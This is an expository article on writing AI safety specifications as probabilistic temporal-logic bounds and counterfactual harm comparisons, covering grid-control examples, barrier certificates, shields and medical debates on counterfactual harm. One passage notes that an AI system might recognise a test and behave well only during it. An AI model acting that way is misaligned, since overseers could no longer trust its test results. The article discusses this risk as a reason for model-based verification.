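# Safety specifications as probability bounds over time, and harm measured against doing nothing

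## Background: trajectories, probabilities and what-if questions

A safety specification is a precise description of which effects of a system are acceptable. Engineers have long used them for equipment that can kill, often as limits on dangerous failures. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2025), in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, describe technical standards that set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure, and a study that checked two airbag designs against the relevant standards. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that AI systems in comparably dangerous roles should have to meet standards at least as strict. Their scheme has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings respond to the AI system's actions; a safety specification; and a verifier, which provides a proof or other quantitative assurance that the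 system meets the specification if the world model is right.

We would like to prove a statement such as "this system will not do unacceptable harm". Nobody can prove or refute it as it stands, because it doesn't specify what counts as harm, over what period, how much probability of harm is tolerable, or whether harm that would have happened anyway counts against the system. We therefore need to turn it into a statement that is true or false of a model.

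*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), a programme thesis from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims and counterfactual queries". A temporal-logic claim is about the order and timing of events, and a probabilistic one also limits how likely those events are. A counterfactual query is a question about what would have happened if something had been different, for instance if the AI system had done nothing. The programme's first thesis, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), includes one such query written as a formula, with a ceiling of one in ten thousand.

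Both kinds of claim need a model of the surroundings. Suppose an AI system that runs a power network sends a command to open a certain switch. Whether the command is harmful depends on facts outside it, such as which streets the switch supplies, whether another line can take over, and how cold the night is. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only relations between a system's inputs and outputs, whereas people usually care about the outcome. But every probability computed with a world model is a probability inside that model, so it is only as reliable as the model.

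### States, trajectories and policies

The state is the full list of values that describe a system and its surroundings at one moment, in as much detail as the modeller chooses. For a power network, it might include the charge in each battery, the condition of each line, the temperature and the demand. Time advances in steps, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states that the system and its surroundings pass through. A policy, or controller, is the rule the AI system uses to choose its action in each situation.

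A Markov chain is the simplest model of how chance moves things from one state to the next. It consists of a set of states and, for each of them, the probabilities of the states that may follow. Those probabilities depend on the present state alone, so anything in the past that matters for the future has to be part of the state. Take a single power cable that can be sound, strained or failed, with one step per hour and these invented probabilities:

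| Now | Sound next hour | Strained next hour | Failed next hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Strained | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If the cable starts out sound, it can fail within three hours in three ways. It can become strained in the first hour and fail in the second (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.020). It can stay sound for an hour, become strained and then fail (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.018). Or it can become strained, stay strained for an hour and then fail (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.010). The probability that the cable fails within three hours is the sum of these, 0.048.

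A Markov decision process adds choices. In each state the controller has one or more actions open to it, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Say that when the cable is strained, the operator can disconnect some customers to lighten the load, and that the cable is then sound an hour later with probability 0.65, still strained with 0.30 and failed with 0.05. A policy that always does this when the cable is strained brings the probability of failure within three hours down from 4.8% to 1.1%. (It also leaves those customers in the dark, and a specification about the cable alone would miss that.)

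Fixing a policy turns a decision process into a Markov chain. Each policy gives its own chain, so comparing two policies means comparing two chains that share the same environment. Analysts often look for the highest or lowest probability of an event under any possible policy. A safety claim about a particular AI system instead concerns the probability of harm under the policy that system already has.

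### Claims about time and probability

Temporal logic has a small vocabulary for describing trajectories, consisting mainly of four operators. In the table, φ and ψ stand for conditions that a state either meets or does not, such as "the cable has failed".

| Operator | Meaning for a trajectory | With a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Next: X φ | φ holds one step from now | (always one step) |
| Eventually: F φ | φ holds at some point | F≤k φ: at some point within k steps |
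| Always: G φ | φ holds at every point | G≤k φ: at every point up to step k |
| Until: φ U ψ | ψ holds at some point, and φ holds at every point before it | φ U≤k ψ: the same, with ψ arriving within k steps |

A formula of this kind is a path property. PRISM is a widely used program that checks probabilistic models, and its manual page *The P operator* defines a path property as a formula that is either true or false for a single path, or trajectory. For example, "the cable fails within three steps" is true of some trajectories and false of others.

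"Always no harm" over the next k steps is the negation of "eventually harm" over the same steps, so their probabilities add up to one. A ceiling of 0.0001 on the probability of "eventually harm" is therefore the same requirement as a floor of 0.9999 on the probability of "always no harm", though the two may not sound equally strict to a reader of a safety report.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which computer scientists proposed in the 1990s, adds an operator for probability. One writes P, then a threshold, then a path property in square brackets. The logic is named for the way possible futures branch out from any given state like a tree, and P measures the total probability of the branches that have the property. The resulting formula is a true-or-false statement about a state of the model rather than about one trajectory, which is what a provable sentence has to be.

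Three formulas show how to read the notation. The first is an example from the manual of PRISM:

P<0.1 [ F≤100 num_errors > 5 ]

In words, the probability that the number of errors exceeds five at some point within 100 steps is less than 10%. A safety bound has the same form.

P≤p [ F≤k harm ]

Aloud: the probability that harm occurs at some point within k steps is at most p. If k covers one day and p is 0.0001, this is the claim that harm occurs within a day with a probability of no more than one in ten thousand. Formulas can also sit inside one another:

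P≥1 [ G ( fault ⇒ P≥0.98 [ F≤120 repaired ] ) ]

The formula means that, with probability one, whenever there is a fault, the chance from that moment of a repair within 120 steps is at least 98%.

Whether the cable meets a probability bound depends on the time limit and the starting state. With a sound cable and a controller that never disconnects anyone, P≤0.05 [ F≤3 failed ] is true, since the probability of failure within three hours is 4.8%. Over four hours the probability rises to 7.9%, which breaks the 5% bound. If the cable starts out strained, the three-hour probability is 35.6%. When a model has several possible starting states, PRISM returns "true" only if the bound holds from all of them, so a model that included both the sound and the strained cable would fail. PRISM can also report the probability itself if the user writes P=? in place of a threshold. This is often more informative,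 because "false" doesn't show how far the system exceeded the bound.

Much of the literature on AI safety instead describes good behaviour with a reward function, a rule that scores what the system does. Dalrymple and colleagues name PCTL as one language for safety specifications, and observe that probabilistic temporal logics and causal counterfactual queries cover properties that reward functions typically cannot express. A system can also fully meet a ceiling on the probability of harm, and then has nothing further to maximise, which is why they want a specification's level of satisfaction to have an upper limit.

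### Interventions and counterfactuals

A PCTL formula applies to one policy at a time. Evaluating it for the AI system and then for another policy gives two probabilities, but comparing them does not show whether the same people would come to harm under both policies. Determining this requires a model that represents chance explicitly, so that both policies can be evaluated under the same random events.

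A structural causal model is such a model. It has one equation for each variable, which gives the variable's value as a function of its direct causes and of background conditions. No variable may cause itself, directly or indirectly. The background conditions, written ω, are everything the policy does not influence, such as weather and chance faults, and the model includes a probability distribution over them. All the randomness is in ω, so the whole trajectory can be calculated from a value of ω and a policy.

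An intervention replaces one equation of the model and leaves the rest alone. Below, that equation is nearly always the one for the AI system's actions, so an intervention means swapping one policy for another while the physics and the weather stay as they are.

A robot on a flat floor makes this concrete. Its position obeys a simple rule:

next position = position + action + noise

Position, action and noise each have two coordinates. The policy chooses the action, and the noise represents bumps and slippage that nobody observes directly. The robot must stay out of the corner of the room where the first coordinate is at least 1 and the second is at least 2. It starts at (0, 0) and takes three steps under its original policy. The right half of the table shows what happens under an alternative policy with the same noise.

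| Step | Noise | Original action | Position reached | Alternative action | Position reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, −0.5) | (0, 1) | (0.1, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (0.1, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.3, 0.25) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.75) | (1, 1) | (0.8, 1.25) |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.35) | (0, 0) | (1.3, 2.1) | (−0.4, −0.2) | (0.9, 1.4) |

Under the original policy, the robot ends up at (1.3, 2.1), inside the forbidden corner. An engineer can afterwards recover the noise in this run by subtracting the previous position and the action from the position reached. She then recalculates the run with the same noise but the alternative policy. The robot now finishes at (0.9, 1.4), outside the corner, so it would have stayed safe in this run under the alternative policy.

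Now suppose she asks what will happen if the alternative policy takes over tomorrow. Tomorrow's noise is unknown, so she has to average over all the noise that might occur, and the answer is a probability, which need not be zero. If the first two steps went as in the table and the third had noise of (0.6, 0.95), the alternative policy would take the robot to (1.0, 2.0), which is just inside the corner. Asking what will happen involves a new draw of the background conditions, while asking what would have happened in this same case keeps the draw fixed. The two answers can favor different policies, since a policy that leads to more accidents overall might still have prevented this accident.

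The subtraction works because the robot's equation has only one solution for the noise. The cable's noise can't be recovered this way. An engineer who sees the cable go from strained to failed learns only that the chance events of that hour were of a kind that breaks a strained cable. Whether the same events would also have broken it under a lighter load depends on how the model relates the two outcomes. An assumption about how outcomes under two policies are related when the background conditions are shared is called a coupling.

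An analyst can make counterfactual comparisons before a system goes into service. The analyst draws a value of ω from the model, uses that same value to calculate the trajectory under each of two policies, notes how the trajectories differ, and repeats this for many draws. The share of pairs in which, say, the robot hits the corner under one policy and misses it under the other estimates the probability of that outcome, and a specification can limit this probability as it can any other.

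### The example of a district's electricity supply

Ammann lists balancing energy grids among the fields where quantitative safety assurances would be useful, and a small version of that task can serve as a running example. Suppose an AI system controls one district's electricity supply. Every minute it decides which batteries to charge or drain, which lines to use, and which streets lose power when there isn't enough for everyone.

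A household comes to harm, by stipulation, if it spends more than four hours of a day without power. This is the harm predicate of the example, the formal condition that holds of a trajectory exactly when a given person, or here a given household, comes to harm in it. Because a Markov model has no memory beyond its present state, the state must include a counter of the minutes that the household has spent without power since midnight. With one step per minute a day has 1,440 steps, and the bound for one household is

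P≤p [ F≤1440 minutes_without_power > 240 ]

The comparison needs a second policy, the do-nothing baseline, which replaces the AI system's policy and is meant to represent the system not acting. Suppose the probability of harm to a particular household on a given day is 2.0% under the baseline and 1.5% under the AI system. Over 10,000 such days, that is about 200 days of harm under the baseline and 150 under the AI system. If p is 0.016, the formula is true under the AI system's policy and false under the baseline. Both probabilities are for a single household, and the probability that at least one household in the district is harmed on a given day is normally higher.

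The background conditions ω for a day are the weather, chance faults in lines and transformers, and everything else the controller cannot affect. For each ω, the world model produces one day under the AI system and one under the baseline. H_AI is the event that the household is harmed under the AI system, and H_0 is the event that it is harmed under the baseline. A bound on harm can then mean three things. A total-risk bound limits P(H_AI), the probability of harm under the AI system. An added-risk bound limits P(H_AI) − P(H_0), how much higher the probability of harm is under the AI system than under the baseline. A new-harm bound limits P(H_AI and not H_0), the probability that the household is harmed under the AI system but would not have been under the baseline with the same ω.

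## Bounding the total probability of harm

A total-risk bound limits P(H_AI), the probability of harm under the AI system, without comparing it to a baseline. If the limit for a household is 1% a day and the world model gives 1.5%, the system fails the specification, whatever the probability would have been under another controller.

### The case for counting all harm

The main advantage of bounding the total probability of harm is that it avoids counterfactual questions. The people who write the specification must define harm and choose a time period and a probability limit, but they don't have to decide what it would mean for the AI system to do nothing, or whether an outage would have happened anyway. The world model only has to be accurate for the policy that will run.

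Standards for other dangerous equipment often take this form too. Dalrymple and colleagues give aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices as examples. They describe a "societal risk curve", which limits how often accidents of a given size may happen. For the district's electricity supply, a curve might allow an outage affecting a hundred households once a year and one affecting ten thousand households once a century (these figures are invented).

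Anyone with the meter readings can also add up a household's days of harm after a year in service and compare the total with the limit, but they cannot count the days of harm that another controller would have caused in the same year. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

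Checking a low limit by counting failures takes a long time, though. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. That is a little generous, since a vehicle that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37% chance of driving its first million without a failure. For 95% confidence, it would need to drive about three million miles without one. At the same confidence, a limit of one in ten thousand days would take about 30,000 days without harm to check, which is 82 years in one district, or a month in a thousand similar districts if their outages are independent. Dalrymple and colleagues add that conditions may change after the test (human drivers may become more aggressive around autonomous cars as they get used to them), and that an AI system might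 recognise a test and behave well only during it. They therefore want a bound that engineers can derive from a model before the system goes into service.

### What makes a system "guaranteed safe"

Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if the world model, the specification and the verifier together produce a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification. The specification must encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation. The world model must include every potential future effect of the system and its surroundings that is relevant to the specification, and should overstate the possibilities where feasible. The definition also allows a set of world models or a probability distribution over them. It applies however the AI system was built, even if the system is a neural network that nobody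 understands.

Dalrymple and colleagues use "guarantee" for results of different strengths. The strongest is a formal proof that the system always meets the specification. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, which the true probability in the model is certain not to exceed. Where neither is available, they accept an estimate of an upper bound that converges to the correct value with more computation.

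Dalrymple and colleagues also rank verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a sound bound whose proof is short enough for people to read and check. Various kinds of testing fill the lower levels. Level 6 is a method that would eventually cover every possible input, level 8 is a method with a known rate of progress towards full coverage, and level 9 is a sound bound. They say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above. This matters for a ceiling of one in ten thousand because an estimate that is only guaranteed to be right eventually could still be wrong by any amount when someone has to decide whether to switch the system on.

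### Computing the bound by working backwards

A computer can find the exact probability of harm for a model with a modest number of states. For example, suppose a power line can be normal, strained or out. Each hour, a normal line becomes strained with probability 0.01 and otherwise stays normal. A strained line goes out with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns to normal. An outage counts as harm, and we want to know the probability of one within a given number of hours.

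Backward recursion starts at the end of the period. With no time left, the probability of a further outage is zero from both working states. With one hour left it is 0.1 from the strained state and still zero from the normal one, since a normal line needs at least two hours to go out. Write N(k) for the probability of an outage within k hours from the normal state and S(k) for the probability from the strained state. Then

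N(k) = 0.99 × N(k−1) + 0.01 × S(k−1)

S(k) = 0.9 × N(k−1) + 0.1

Each line averages over what may happen in the next hour, using the probabilities already computed for the hours after it.

| Hours left | From normal | From strained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.00199 | 0.1009 |
| 4 | 0.00298 | 0.1018 |
| 24 | 0.0226 | 0.1194 |

The line therefore stays within a limit of 0.2% over three hours but exceeds it over four. Adding up every trajectory separately would give the same numbers, but the number of trajectories multiplies with each hour, while the recursion repeats the same two sums. A day in one-minute steps takes 1,440 rounds, which is easy to compute. The main obstacle is the number of states, since a hundred lines with three possible conditions each have 3¹⁰⁰ joint states, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

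Backward recursion can also cover every possible controller at once. Suppose that an operator who finds the line strained may disconnect some customers, which lowers the probability of an outage in the next hour from 0.1 to 0.02. If the computer picks the worse action for each state and hour, it gets the highest probability of harm that any policy could cause, which is 0.00199 over three hours. If it picks the better action, it gets the lowest, 0.0004. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, define these as the maximal and minimal values of a state, with no time limit. (An MDP is a Markov decision process.)

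If even the highest probability of harm is below the limit, every controller is safe in the model and engineers don't have to analyse the neural network. But this is unrealistic when the controller has real power. In the district, a policy could cut off every street all day, so the worst case is certain harm. Engineers must then either analyse the AI system's actual policy or restrict what the system can do.

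### Certificates for systems with infinitely many states

Battery charge, voltage and temperature vary continuously, so a realistic grid has infinitely many states and no table can list them all. Engineers can instead look for a certificate, a function V that gives every state a number, with higher numbers nearer to harm. Such a function proves that the probability of harm is at most p if it meets four conditions:

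- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 in every state where the system may start.
- V is at least 1/p in every state that counts as harm.
- Until harm occurs, the expected value of V after the next step is never higher than its present value.

A quantity whose expected value never rises is called a supermartingale, and functions like V are called supermartingale certificates or barrier certificates.

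A gambling example shows why the conditions are enough. Suppose a gambler enters a casino with £1, cannot borrow, and finds only games that are fair or worse. Her expected wealth can never exceed £1. If she had a 2 in 10,000 chance of reaching £10,000 and stopping there, her expected wealth would be at least £2, since she cannot go into debt. So her chance of reaching £10,000 is at most 1 in 10,000.

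The proof for V is the same. If we freeze V when harm first occurs, its expected value after any number of steps is still at most 1. Since V is never negative and is at least 1/p wherever harm occurs, that expected value is also at least 1/p times the probability that harm has occurred by then, so this probability is at most p. For p = 10⁻⁴, V has to be at least 10,000 wherever harm occurs.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of steps, so the bound holds for all future time. A bound that strong may be unnecessary or impossible. The power line above will eventually go out with probability one, so no certificate of this kind can give it a bound below 100%. A bound over a limited time is possible if V depends on the time left as well as the state. Backward recursion provides such a function for the line. Dividing each probability in the table by 0.00199 gives a V of 1 for a normal line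 with three hours left, about 0.5 for a normal line with two hours left, about 50 for a strained line with two hours left, and about 503 for an outage. The expected value after the first hour is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 50, which is 1 again, as the fourth condition requires. For continuous systems, *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles* (2026) reports that time-varying certificates gave higher certified probabilities of safety than fixed ones on every benchmark and time limit tested.

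Finding a certificate takes much more work than checking one. The usual approach since about 2022 is to train a neural network to serve as the function V. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method that guarantees, for a general class of random systems over unlimited time, that the system reaches a target region without entering an unsafe region on the way, with whatever probability the user chooses. One program proposes a candidate V and another tests whether it meets the conditions. Any states found to break them are added to the training, and the cycle repeats. Only the test has to be correct, so the program that proposes V does not need to be trusted.

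To test infinitely many states, the program divides the space into small cells, checks one point in each, and uses a limit on how steeply V can change to cover the rest of the cell. The steeper V may be, the smaller the cells must be. Strict bounds therefore take more computation, because V has to rise from 1 to 1/p between the starting states and the unsafe ones. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) address this in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* by training the network on the logarithm of V. For p = 10⁻⁴, the logarithm rises from 0 to about 9.2, while V itself would rise from 1 to 10,000.

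### What researchers have verified

Using logarithmic certificates and tighter estimates of steepness, Badings and colleagues bounded the probability of failure at one in ten thousand on small systems. They tested neural controllers with three hidden layers of 128 neurons on tasks such as balancing a pendulum and avoiding collisions. On all the tasks with two state variables, and on one of the two tasks with three, they certified a 99.9999% probability of success. Their procedure also adjusts the controller during certification, so the certified controller may differ from the original.

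In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) work in continuous time, where the fourth condition involves the derivatives of V and is harder to check. They aimed for a success probability of 95%. To see how the amount of computation grows with the number of variables, they used a standard random process in which that number can be raised. They also trained a controller and a certificate together for a model of the XV-15, a NASA tilt-rotor aircraft, as it passes from near-hover to forward flight.

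| Work | System | State variables | Certified success | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badings and colleagues | Four control tasks | 2 | 99.99% | 51–138 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | Two control tasks | 3 | 99.99% | 400–509 seconds |
| Badings and colleagues | One control task | 4 | 99.99%, in 5 of 10 attempts | Up to 90 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 3 | 95% | 11 minutes |
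| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 4 | 95% | 71 minutes |
| Kong and colleagues | Random process | 5 | 95% | 32 hours |
| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | 95% | 23 hours |

The earlier method that Kong and colleagues used for comparison ran out of memory at three variables, so this is progress. But a success probability of 95% allows one run in twenty to fail, 500 times the ceiling of one in ten thousand. The controllers may well be much safer than their certificates guarantee. In simulation, all the controllers that Kong and colleagues trained together with certificates reached the target safely every time.

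Kong and colleagues also handled ten variables in about a minute and a half by checking a million randomly chosen states instead of the whole space. The certified probability was 99.9994%, provided V also behaves properly in a region nobody has checked. With confidence close to 100%, that region makes up at most about 0.013% of the space. This is awkward for a low limit on harm, because a one-in-ten-thousand accident might happen in just such a rare part of the state space.

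The district's supply is far larger than any of these systems, since its fifty batteries alone have fifty charge levels to track. One way to handle larger problems is to split them up. *Compositional Policy Learning in Stochastic Control Systems with Formal Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) divides a journey through nine rooms into shorter legs, trains a controller with a certificate for each leg, and combines the guarantees. The limit on each leg must then be stricter than the limit on the whole journey. For example, if eight legs share a budget of 10⁻⁴ equally, each gets 1.25 × 10⁻⁵.

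Another idea is to derive a certificate from the value function that reinforcement learning usually estimates. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to earn reward, and the value function gives the reward to expect from each state onwards. Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove in *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* that, with a suitable reward, this function yields a valid certificate. Their result covers only properties that hold with probability one, and their experiments used a small grid world, so it doesn't yet help with a limit such as 10⁻⁴. The £59 million ARIA programme whose first thesis Dalrymple wrote is funding further work on supermartingale certificates for temporal logic.

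### Shields that block risky actions

When engineers can't verify a controller, they can add a shield, a program that checks each action the controller proposes against a model and replaces the action if its computed risk is too high. The controller can be of any kind, because the shield deals only with its proposed actions.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a typical rule. The shield allows an action if the probability of harm over the next h steps stays within a threshold, assuming the safest possible choices after that action. If no action qualifies, the shield allows actions whose risk is close to that of the safest one. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies shields to tasks with between 81 and about 100,000 states, the largest being a version of Pac-Man. The limits on the probability of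 harm range from 5% down to 0.1%.

A rule based only on the present state can let risk accumulate. Suppose the threshold is 1%, and every hour the controller takes an action that has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage. A safe course is always available after the action, so the shield allows it each time, yet the probability of an outage over 24 hours reaches 11%. Heck and colleagues point out that the usual probabilistic shields do not guarantee that total risk stays below the limit.

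They also prove that no shield can guarantee this without sometimes interfering with a safe controller. Suppose a system enters one of two states with equal probability, each state offers a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of harm is 50%. A controller that would choose the fatal action in only one state is within the limit, but one that would choose it in both is certain to cause harm. A shield observes only the state that comes up and has no record of what the controller would have done in the other. If it allows the fatal action in both states, it fails to stop the second controller. If it blocks the action in either state, it interferes with a safe controller that would choose the fatal action only in that state.

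Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep track of the history. A pessimistic version, which assumes the worst about the branches that did not occur, is safe, but in their experiments it permitted no more than a shield that tolerates no avoidable risk. They got better results by starting from a safe shield and adding permitted actions one at a time from recorded runs. This shield stays safe as it gradually becomes less restrictive, though it may need many records.

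Other shields give up some certainty in return for flexibility. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) describes a shield that multiplies the controller's preference for each action by the action's probability of being safe, then rescales the results to add up to one. If a controller is evenly split between an action that is 99% safe and one that is 90% safe, the shielded controller still picks the riskier action 48% of the time. *ProSh* (2025) needs no model of the environment, but its guarantee depends on the accuracy of a learned estimate of risk, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

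### Harm the system could not prevent

The main objection to a total-risk bound is that it counts harm against the AI system that the system did not cause and could not have prevented. In the district, a limit of 1% rules out the AI system, even though the system would have lowered a household's daily risk from 2.0% to 1.5%. Over 10,000 days, the household then suffers on average 50 more days of harm than it would have with the AI system.

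A limit on the total probability of harm may be too strict for any controller to meet. If storms bring down so many lines that even the best policy leaves a risk of 1.2%, no controller can meet a limit of 1%. Heck and colleagues assume in their proofs that at least one policy meets the limit, which is reasonable for a theorem about shields but may be false for a real district.

A fixed limit also favours using AI systems where they are needed least. Suppose a controller halves the background risk in two districts, from 0.5% to 0.25% in one and from 4% to 2% in the other. A 1% limit allows it to run only in the first district, where it prevents 25 days of harm per household in every 10,000 days, compared with the 200 it would have prevented in the second.

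Defenders of the bound can answer that the limit need not be 1%. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to encode criteria that a society has deliberated over. A society that knows its grid fails households on 2.0% of days can set the limit at 2.0%, or at 1.8% if it wants some improvement. The operator can take the background figure from past records, without modelling what would have happened on a particular day. Some would add that residents have good reason to care about total risk, since a house gets just as cold whatever caused the outage. That is a good reason to build a second line, but rejecting the better controller would not get the line built.

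Setting the limit at the background risk works for the average day but less well when conditions vary. Suppose one day in ten is stormy, and the baseline's risk is 11% on stormy days and 1% on calm ones, which averages 2.0%. The AI system cuts the risk on stormy days to 6% and leaves calm days unchanged, which averages 1.5%. If the 2.0% limit has to hold from every starting state, the AI system fails whenever the day starts with a storm, even though it reduces the risk only on those days. A controller that nearly doubled the risk on calm days, from 1% to 1.9%, would pass on every calm day.

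One could set the limit slightly above the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from the same state. The shielding rule that permits actions close to the safest one works similarly when no action meets its threshold. A limit set this way needs no do-nothing baseline, but it can still be strict. If the best policy could achieve 1.2%, a margin of 0.1 percentage points would exclude the controller at 1.5%.

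One could instead set a separate limit for each kind of day, 11% for storms and 1% for calm weather. That treats both controllers as most people would want. But these limits are the baseline's probabilities of harm under those conditions, so whoever sets them has to know P(H_0) as well as P(H_AI).

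## Bounding the increase in risk over doing nothing

Instead of setting a separate limit for each kind of day, an added-risk bound puts the comparison with the baseline into the specification itself:

P(H_AI) − P(H_0) ≤ δ

The number δ is the largest increase in risk that the specification allows. Both terms are interventional probabilities, so an analyst can compute each one by running a single policy in the world model and averaging over the background conditions. For the household whose daily risk is 1.5% under the AI system and 2.0% under the baseline, the difference is −0.5 percentage points, so the system passes whenever δ is zero or more. A regulator who wants to require a reduction in risk can set δ below zero, in which case this system would pass at −0.3 points and fail at −0.6.

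Harm that would happen under either policy appears in both terms and cancels, so storms alone don't make a controller fail the bound. If δ is zero and the bound must hold for each kind of day, the controller that reduces the risk only on stormy days passes, and the one that nearly doubles it on calm days fails.

### Differences and ratios

A specification can also bound the ratio of the two probabilities, requiring P(H_AI) / P(H_0) ≤ r. In the running example the ratio is 0.75. The difference and the ratio always show the same direction of change in risk, but a limit on one can allow an increase that a limit on the other forbids, especially when the baseline risk is very small. The table uses invented risks, a difference limit of 0.01 percentage points (one in ten thousand) and a ratio limit of 1.1.

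| Daily risk under baseline | Daily risk under AI system | Difference | Ratio | Difference limit | Ratio limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 1.5% | −0.5 points | 0.75 | Pass | Pass |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | +0.00099 points | 100 | Pass | Fail |
| 20% | 21% | +1 point | 1.05 | Fail | Pass |

In the second row, the AI system multiplies the risk by a hundred, but a single household would suffer about one extra day of harm in 277 years. Across ten million such households, the expected number harmed each day rises from 1 to 100, and the difference limit would have allowed about 1,000. In the third row, the ratio limit allows a hundred extra days of harm per household in every 10,000 days.

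The ratio is also hard to estimate where it would be most useful. If the baseline risk is one in ten million per day, a million simulated days will most likely contain no harm, so the estimated ratio will have a zero in its denominator. Estimating the baseline as zero changes the difference by only one in ten million. The medical literature discussed below compares treatments by differences. From here on, "added-risk bound" means the difference form.

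### Measuring the two risks separately

Estimating the difference between the overall probabilities under the AI system and under the baseline doesn't require knowing how a particular day would have gone under the other policy. An engineer can simulate some days with the AI system and other days with the baseline. A network operator can run a randomised trial, assigning districts by lot to one policy or the other for a year. The difference is also the same under any choice of coupling, which is an assumption about how the outcomes under the two policies are related.

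The trial may still have to be large. Suppose it records 10,000 household-days (one household observed for one day) under each policy. The estimated difference would then be around −0.5 points, with a margin of about 0.36 either way at 95% confidence, which is enough to show an improvement. Narrowing the margin to 0.01 points would take about 13 million household-days under each policy, or a year of readings from some 36,000 households. These calculations assume that households are harmed independently, but one fault can cut off a whole street, so the trial would need to be even larger.

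### The view that a decision needs nothing more

Some statisticians hold that a decision-maker should base the decision only on the two probabilities. Dawid and Senn (2023) argue this for medicine in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. A doctor knows some characteristics of a patient and how often similar patients recover with and without a treatment. Dawid and Senn argue that the doctor should treat the patient exactly when the recovery rate is higher with the treatment.

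Let pᵢ be patient i's probability of recovery with treatment and qᵢ the probability without it. The expected number of recoveries is the sum of qᵢ over all patients, plus the sum of pᵢ − qᵢ over those who get the treatment. Treating a patient raises this total if pᵢ − qᵢ is positive and lowers it if negative, so no rule that uses the same information can produce more expected recoveries than treating only the patients with a positive difference.

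Dawid and Senn are answering the computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl, who want doctors to also consider the probability that a patient would recover only if treated and the probability that the patient would recover only if left untreated. In one of their examples, 49% of patients recover with treatment and 21% without. Suppose these are entirely different people, so that the treatment saves the first group and kills the second. A doctor who takes "first, do no harm" to mean that each death from treatment counts three times would compare 49 with 63 (three times 21) and withhold the treatment. Then 21% of patients would recover, when 49% could have. Dawid and Senn find it hard to see how this could be ethical.

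Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, reach a similar result with two revolvers. The player faces a one-in-six chance of death and can switch to a gun with a one-in-seven chance. If the two outcomes are independent, there are 6 chances in 42 that switching saves the player and 5 in 42 that it kills the player. Under a rule that counts a death caused by switching twice as heavily as a life saved, the harm of switching outweighs the benefit by 10 to 6, so the player should keep the more dangerous gun. An added-risk bound compares only one sixth with one seventh, so it allows the switch.

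Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, compare the two notions of harm. Counterfactual harm occurs when a patient does worse with a treatment than they would have done without it. Interventionist harm occurs when a patient gets a treatment whose expected outcome, given everything relevant that is known about them, is worse than the expected outcome without it. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that a doctor may follow the accepted standard of care by prescribing a treatment that is as good on average as the alternative, even though some patients would have done better on the alternative. So medical ethics, as doctors practise it, doesn't obviously forbid counterfactual harm. Like Dawid and Senn, they also conclude that more people will generally die when policy-makers optimise to avoid counterfactual harm.

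Rankings by counterfactual harm can also go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct a case with three options for latent tuberculosis: no treatment, strong antibiotics and weak antibiotics. Possible outcomes range from death, through drug-resistant disease, to a complete cure. At least half of the patients do better on strong antibiotics than on none, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two thirds do worse on weak antibiotics than on none. Expected utilities cannot form such a circle, because each option gets a single number. (The circle needs at least three possible outcomes. If the only question is whether a household was harmed, and harms caused and prevented count equally, counting them gives the same ranking as comparing the two probabilities.)

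Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, dispute the charge of incoherence. They prove that preferences about counterfactual harm satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, provided that the decision-maker ranks complete situations, including what would have happened under the alternatives. They also apply the roulette numbers to a judge who can release a defendant or set cash bail, where 83% of defendants avoid rearrest if released, against 86% under bail. If the outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of defendants and causes one for 12%. A judge can rationally prefer release because the state would be responsible for that 12%.

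This seems right, and it shows how much the decision-theoretic argument assumes. Dawid and Senn prove that their rule yields the most recoveries, but not that the number of recoveries is all that matters. Anyone who gives extra weight to harm that a doctor or a machine causes rejects that assumption. A bound on added risk builds it in, because it treats one household harmed and one household spared as cancelling out.

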